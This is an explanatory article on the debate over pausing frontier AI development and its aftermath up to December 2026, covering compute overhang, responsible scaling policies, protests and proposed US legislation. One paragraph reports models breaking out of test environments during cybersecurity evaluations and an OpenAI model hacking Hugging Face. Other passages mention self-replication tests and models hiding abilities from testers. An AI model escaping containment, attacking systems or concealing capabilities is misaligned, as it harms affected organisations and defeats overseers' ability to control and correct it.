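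Belrose did not expect a pause to cover research on better chips, which governments would find harder to restrict because people also use GPUs for games and science. Better chips would improve even existing models during the pause, by lowering the cost of having a model try many ideas and check its own work.

### How big the jump would be

Belrose mainly feared what would happen after a pause ended. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year one. She thought this compute overhang might cause a fast takeoff, in which AI improves too suddenly for people to notice and correct its faults. At the same rate, computing power per dollar would grow by only about 15 per cent during a six-month pause like the one FLI wanted.

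Later research makes it possible to estimate what these multiples would be worth. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. The researchers related the score, C, to training compute, F, by the formula C = k ln F + b, where b stands for the quality of the training methods and k is about 0.168. Multiplying compute by 16 therefore adds 0.168 × ln 16, or about 0.47:

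| Length of pause | Improvement in hardware | Jump in capability score | Equivalent at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 0.02 | 2 weeks |
| 10 years | 16 times | 0.47 | 10 months |
| 20 years | 256 times | 0.93 | 20 months |

On these figures, the hardware saved up over ten years would produce a jump less than half the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate is rough, because k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models and could change over such long periods. Even a small jump could matter a lot if it produced models able to speed up AI research. Still, the overhang from better chips looks much less alarming than might be expected from a factor of 16.

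People also use "overhang" to mean how fast companies could enlarge their biggest training run once a ban ended. This depends on money and data centres as well as chip prices. Suppose the biggest run would otherwise have grown fourfold each year. After a six-month pause, it would be half the size it would have been, and companies that had kept buying chips could double it at once, which is far more than a 15 per cent increase. If the ban had led them to cancel their orders, they would catch up slowly, which is why Manheim cared so much about whether companies knew when a pause would end.

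Holly Elmore, who campaigned for a pause, acknowledged that overhang was a fair objection. One remedy is a limit on training that rises on a schedule instead of being lifted all at once. Belrose replied that the hardware available to developers would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. For example, to close a ten-year gap over the following five years, a regulator would have to double the limit six times, four times for the backlog and twice for new progress. That is once every ten months, three times the normal rate. If the regulator instead raised the limit at the normal rate, the gap would never close, and the regulator would have to enforce the limit indefinitely as powerful computers became cheap. Belrose also doubted that politicians would stick to a careful schedule.

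### Better methods matter more than better chips

Training methods improve even faster than hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their figures ranged from no fall to fiftyfold. Belrose put hardware improvement at about 32 per cent a year. If developers could use no more compute than before, their models would still gain about 0.3 a year on the capability score. Starting from GPT-4's 1.60, they would reach 2.5 in three years, roughly level with o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. This assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements at the same rate without large experiments, which is doubtful.

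Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) responded to OpenAI's proposal to base shared limits on this measure. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and he credited better algorithms.

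His colleague Sam McCandlish said that regulators relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On the discussion site LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If the most dangerous abilities need that much compute, inspectors can still look for it.

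All this weakens Belrose's claim that a pause would hold back alignment research, because researchers would have had better and better models to study under a fixed limit on compute. But it also means such a pause would gain less time than its supporters hoped. It makes the limit hard to schedule too, since a regulator worried about overhang would want it to rise, while one who shared Thomas Larsen's worry about better methods would want it to fall.

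Belrose had also assumed that progress would be gradual if nobody interfered. She thought that each increase in compute brought a smaller improvement than the last, and that apparent leaps in ability mostly vanished when researchers chose better measures. Epoch AI has since found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This acceleration was not the sudden jump she feared, but it happened without a pause and came from a new method rather than stockpiled chips.

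### Stein-Perlman's test for any slowdown

Zach Stein-Perlman thought that asking whether slowing AI was good or bad was too vague. He proposed judging each plan by its effect on four things:

- the time left before anyone deploys a critical system, meaning one that could cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned, or prevent one if aligned
- the length of "crunch time", the period just before that deployment
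- how careful the labs that build critical systems are
- how willing those labs are to coordinate instead of racing

He cared most about crunch time because he expected safety research to be especially productive then. He wrote that a plan could delay critical systems and still shorten crunch time, if companies made up the lost progress after the slowdown ended.

Stein-Perlman expected a short American moratorium beginning in 2023 to delay critical systems slightly. Progress would then be faster for a while, at a stage when models were stronger and time mattered more. Foreign labs would have caught up, so there would be more leading labs, in more countries, and coordination would be harder. He also expected the average level of safety to fall, because he considered the existing leaders relatively careful. He therefore judged the moratorium bad on three of the four counts. A longer one would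 delay critical systems more, but labs beyond its reach would eventually take the lead.

He thought a strong global treaty would be great, and so would an agreement among all the leading labs to slow down during crunch time. But he thought that if the same labs slowed down in 2023, they would use up their lead too early. These views depend heavily on his belief that the leading labs were unusually careful, so they would not persuade Bensinger, who thought it hardly mattered which lab came first.

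### Pausing at the brink

The anonymous researcher at an AI lab, who also opposed public campaigning, wanted a conditional pause. Companies would carry on until a model showed a set level of danger in tests, then stop until they could show they had dealt with the risk. The researcher suggested testing whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help, and stopping when it could do 80 per cent of the necessary subtasks with 80 per cent reliability. Safety researchers would then have stronger models to work with during the pause. A conditional pause would also win support more easily, because most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous AI, and companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing. Companies later adopted a similar idea in their responsible scaling policies.

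The researcher added that Belrose's optimism about alignment made no difference to this argument, because the question was whether people would do better with a pause than without one. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent can still want a pause that would cut it to 3 per cent.

In his interview, Shulman went further and argued that an early pause could be a waste. He expected progress to speed up greatly once AI could automate AI research, and thought that having six months for safety work at that point, instead of two, could matter enormously. If AI were by then speeding up research tenfold, a six-month pause would delay as much progress as five years of research at the old pace. He also expected clearer evidence of danger and more political support by then. A voluntary pause in 2023, he thought, might use up the chance to pause later and give an advantage to the companies and countries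 that cared least about safety. For these reasons he did not support FLI's letter, though he was open to a binding agreement among the great powers.

Several people doubted that anyone would recognise the right moment to pause. Commenters asked Stein-Perlman what signs would mark the start of crunch time, and one insisted that it had already begun. Stein-Perlman expected about a year's warning, from models whose abilities were nearly dangerous. Manheim pointed out that treaties take years to negotiate. He could not see how to write a clear criterion for too much risk, so he wanted a fixed limit in the meantime. The researcher answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" was itself a criterion, and not a good one.

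Others rejected the idea that there could be only one pause. They argued that an early pause would give governments practice and working institutions, and one of Stein-Perlman's commenters thought an American moratorium could become the basis for a treaty. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments learned how to impose restrictions, but many people came to resent them, which suggests that an early pause could make a later one easier or harder. A pause in AI training would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown, but if nothing useful came of it, it would be harder to win support for a second one.

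The researcher had thought there was a negligible chance that a model could escape during testing, or hide its abilities from the testers, before it failed a strict version of the test. In 2026, models broke out of their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations, and one of OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The researcher had meant a more serious kind of escape, in which a model copies itself to somewhere its developer cannot shut it down. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, Sam Altman confirmed that OpenAI had paused training on the models involved. As Shulman had predicted, visible danger made a pause easier to accept, but the danger became visible only after the model had attacked another company.

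## Public campaigns and company commitments, October 2023 to December 2026

In 2023 most people working on AI safety tried to influence the field from within, by taking jobs at AI companies, advising officials or testing models. Holly Elmore called this the inside game. In her essay for the September debate, she argued that they had neglected the outside game, or public pressure on companies and governments. She wanted people to campaign for a global moratorium on frontier models that would last until it was safe to proceed.

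### Elmore's case for campaigning

Elmore came from the animal welfare movement, where the two approaches help each other. The Humane League negotiates with food companies and also holds protests, while more radical activists break into factory farms to film the animals. Companies make promises when the alternative looks worse. Elmore thought that AI companies had little reason to accept voluntary limits while nobody was pressing them, and that under enough pressure they might beg outside evaluators to inspect their models.

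Above all, she wanted companies to have to show that advanced AI was safe, rather than safety advocates having to show that it was dangerous. The slogan "Pause AI" expressed this in two words, whereas "Align AI" needed a long explanation and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. She argued that campaigners could leave the drafting of laws to legislators, and that even clumsy rules could delay AI development. US federal agencies took an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment, and some experts thought catastrophic AI might be only five years away.

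She also opposed waiting to pause until AI was about to become dangerous. Like others in the debate, she doubted that anyone could recognise that point. She added that a pause starting so late would leave no margin of safety if someone broke it, and that campaigners could not predict how long it would take to win a pause.

Polls showed majority support for her position. In the week after FLI released its letter, YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research group, repeated the survey with a more neutral question and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. The idea was not a fringe one, but these polls are weak evidence of how many people would vote or march for it.

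The biggest drawback Elmore saw was that AI might become a partisan issue. She imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents then starting to favour faster development. She thought AI would become political whatever campaigners did, and that a broad coalition was the best protection.

### Would public pressure make AI safer?

The anonymous researcher at an AI lab agreed that campaigns could work and that companies should have to prove their products safe. But the researcher thought the best alignment work happened at the leading labs and was technical and hard to explain, and worried that labs that had to please the public would instead do safety work that looked good. At worst, the researcher feared, compliance and public relations departments would replace the safety teams.

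The researcher thought politicians would face the same temptation, and compared the likely results to bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power. If the public turned against training models on human feedback, governments might restrict it so heavily that labs switched to AI that improved itself, which the researcher considered much more dangerous. Governments could also become deadlocked over a well-known and controversial issue. The argument assumes that labs would do better work if the public left them alone, which is doubtful when they are also competing to release products.

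Stephen Clare accepted that a pause might be good policy but argued in October 2023 that it was bad politics. He took his model from opponents of new housing in Britain. He wrote that the most effective of them was called the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not Pause Housebuilding. It had helped shape a planning system that granted permission infrequently and often attached onerous conditions. He suggested that AI campaigners ask for independent audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for people who lost their jobs. He also argued that a company should not release a new model unless it could prove the model safe.

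Commenters replied that this was close to what Elmore already wanted, and that successful movements had often asked for more than they expected to get. One commenter thought Extinction Rebellion's call for Britain to reach net zero emissions by 2025 had made a target of 2050 seem moderate. Clare's position had some support in Rethink Priorities' survey, in which 70 per cent of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI much as it regulates food and medicines, while 51 per cent wanted a pause.

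### Pauses written into company policy

On 19 September 2023, during the debate, Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This was the conditional pause the anonymous researcher wanted, except that the company would enforce it on itself.

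Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the policy, called such policies "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wanted a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into the policies. He expected companies to make promises first and governments to turn them into law later. Developers would have to stop before training a model that might be able to seize power unless they understood its inner workings well enough to rule out deception.

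Hubinger's plan relied on tests to show what a model could do. He wrote that developers could run these "reliably and robustly", but a commenter objected that people kept finding new ways to get more out of existing models. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated this. Anthropic later ran into the same difficulty. In an October 2024 review, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, although it judged the risk to be low. In February 2026, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research.

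Anthony Aguirre of FLI objected instead that a company that decides for itself when to pause and resume is under the same competitive pressure that made it race. He wanted developers to have to satisfy an outside body before they continued.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supported both approaches with reservations. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of misaligned AI running the world at between 10 and 90 per cent if people built advanced AI soon. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now, and the pause would cover better chips and training methods as well as larger models.

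He was less sure about the partial pause that campaigners were more likely to get. He thought a US law limiting training compute would probably be good if it had broad public support, even before other countries joined. He thought an executive order would be bad if it was patchily enforced and the next president would probably cancel it. He liked responsible scaling policies because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could all support them, but he thought governments would also need to impose stricter rules.

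Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe thought this kind of moderation was doing harm. They complained that many safety advocates privately wanted AI progress to stop but publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies because a halt seemed unrealistic. They called this lying because it predictably left people with a false belief. It also allowed companies to tell politicians that people who wanted a halt were a small minority.

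Commenters answered that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, and that some of the people accused might disagree with Leahy. But one commenter cited Sam Altman, whose case is harder to defend. When a senator asked him about his worst fears in May 2023, Altman spoke of "significant harm to the world" and did not mention extinction, although he had earlier called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Karnofsky's post is a better model, because he said publicly that he would prefer a pause and explained why he was supporting something weaker.

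### What became of Anthropic's promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word. Competition weakened the commitment, as Aguirre had warned, before Anthropic ever had to pause under it.

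In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises regular public risk reports, some with outside review, and publishes nonbinding safety goals.

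Anthropic's one remaining promise to delay applies if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would then hold back until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. This is very close to what Scott Alexander called a surgical pause, and has the same weakness, which is that it requires no delay in a close race.

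There is no public record of a scaling policy forcing a company to stop training. No halt appears in Anthropic's log up to May 2026, and in July the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI did pause, but in response to one of its models attacking Hugging Face rather than to a failed test.

Hubinger's hope that governments would build on the policies has come closer to being met. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policies served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but it does not set a level of danger at which they must stop.

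### Protests and public statements

Elmore went on to lead PauseAI US, part of a network of groups campaigning for a moratorium. Protests have drawn small crowds. About 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). On 5 December, hundreds marched through London with Extinction Rebellion, whose climate protests Clare's critics had held up as an example. The marchers wanted AI regulation and a halt to data centre expansion.

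Other campaigners have adopted the demand for a halt. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered a nationwide protest on 20 October that called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for new laws from Congress. This is the coalition Elmore hoped for, but its members joined for different reasons, so a rule that satisfied opponents of data centres might do nothing about deceptive models.

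FLI also changed its request from a pause lasting a number of months to a ban with conditions for ending it. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The ban would have allowed companies to continue beyond GPT-4, but the statement did not define the point at which they would have to stop.

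### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not call for an immediate halt. It blurs Elmore's distinction, because the public pressure came from insiders.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. This fits the anonymous researcher's expectation that support for slowing down would grow as models became more powerful. The protests may also have contributed, but Amodei did not give them as a reason.

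Amodei still opposed a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits were great, and he believed companies could build it safely. He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

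Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard. FLI had asked all companies to pause at the same time, for more than four times as long. In 2023 David Manheim doubted that outsiders could trust a halt by a single company. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which could make claims of a pause easier to check.

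The delay probably gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. That is about one day for every two or three weeks without pretraining. Anthropic had stopped one large training run, but its research continued. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. It expected more from Amodei's waiting periods, including a 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying voluntarily:

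| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians have wide uncertainty and assume that developers repeat the wait as their models improve. A wait has more effect than a late training run because it keeps the newest models out of the research that produces the next ones. Larsen and Manheim had mainly proposed controls on large models and the computers used to train them. If AI is doing much of the research, regulators also need to control how companies use the models they already have.

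Lifland and his colleagues wanted to go much further. They thought it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and that America's lead over China was far too short to allow this without an international agreement. They favored pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then trying to negotiate. If the talks failed, they favored resuming as slowly as possible without losing to China. Thomas Larsen, who had not wanted an immediate pause in 2023, helped write the group's *AI 2027* scenario.

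Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. That same year Matthew Barnett, who had worried about losing the benefits of AI to a long pause, co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

### Congress and the parties

None of the main proposals to regulate frontier AI in the US Congress had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, much as Larsen had recommended:

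| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Manheim's law would have banned the largest models by default, whereas the American proposals would let development continue unless a regulator intervened. These proposals have more in common with Clare's audits and reviews than with Elmore's moratorium.

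Elmore's fear that AI would become partisan has come partly true. Democrats wrote the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Trump did not take up the slogan "Pause AI". In September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). His adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning industry control of its own regulators. Irreplaceable's page for the October protest, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, both on the left, among the partners. If the pattern continues, a pause could become a cause for Trump's opponents, the reverse of what Elmore imagined.

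Some coalitions still cross party lines. PauseAI and FLI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the Progressive Democrats of America, trade unions, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, signed FLI's statement on superintelligence.

Voters seemed less divided than politicians in 2025. In a poll FLI published with its statement, 64 per cent of American adults thought that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Gallup found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Support was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans.
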